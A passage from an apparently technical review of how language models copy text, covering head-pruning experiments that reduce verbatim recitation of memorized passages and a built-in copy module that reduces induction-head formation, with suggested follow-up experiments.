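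Models can also reproduce passages memorized in training that don't appear in the prompt. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) gave models the opening tokens of such passages and counted how often the models continued them word for word, before and after removing heads that weren't needed for predicting ordinary text. In Pythia-6.9b, removing 374 of the 1,024 heads cut the number of exact 32-token continuations from 20,000 to 3,500 and slightly improved predictions on the benchmark used to choose the heads.

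Removing heads at random reduced recitation by a similar amount but badly damaged the models' general predictions. Removing different sets of heads also reduced recitation, so recitation seems to depend on many heads.

Reciting a memorized passage is a different task from copying out of the prompt, because a token induction head needs an earlier occurrence to attend to. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not test which of the removed heads could copy tokens or concepts. They also counted only exact matches, so a passage with one changed word would count as forgotten. A useful follow-up would remove only the top token heads and score the continuations for meaning as well as wording. If the model still recited passages exactly, it would have a way to reproduce text word for word without the verbatim route.

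### Models with a separate copying module

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave models a built-in way to copy tokens. Their module points to earlier positions in the text and predicts the tokens found there. The model combines this prediction with its usual one:

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{usual}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

Here $v$ is a possible next token and $\lambda$ is the weight on copying, which the model sets at each position. The model learns through ordinary training when and where to copy.

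Models with the module formed fewer induction heads. On repeated random sequences totaling 128 tokens, Godey and Artzi counted 4 in 1.7-billion-parameter models with the module and 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size. Yet among models that could attend to the whole text, those with the module copied better. At a length of 2,048 tokens, they still predicted the repeated half almost perfectly, while the ordinary model did worse than a uniform guess over its vocabulary.

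Hapax training also left a model with few strong induction heads, but by discouraging copying. Here copying is still useful, but the module does much of it. In both cases, the number of induction heads depends on how useful they are to the rest of the model.

The module can only predict tokens that are already in the text, so it can take over the verbatim route but can't translate. If the two routes are separate, concept heads should form in these models as usual. Godey and Artzi tested only token copying, but their models would allow a cleaner version of the paraphrase experiment. Setting $\lambda$ to zero would switch off most exact copying without removing any attention heads. If the model then reworded a passage and kept its meaning, the rewording could not be a result of damaging the heads' other functions.
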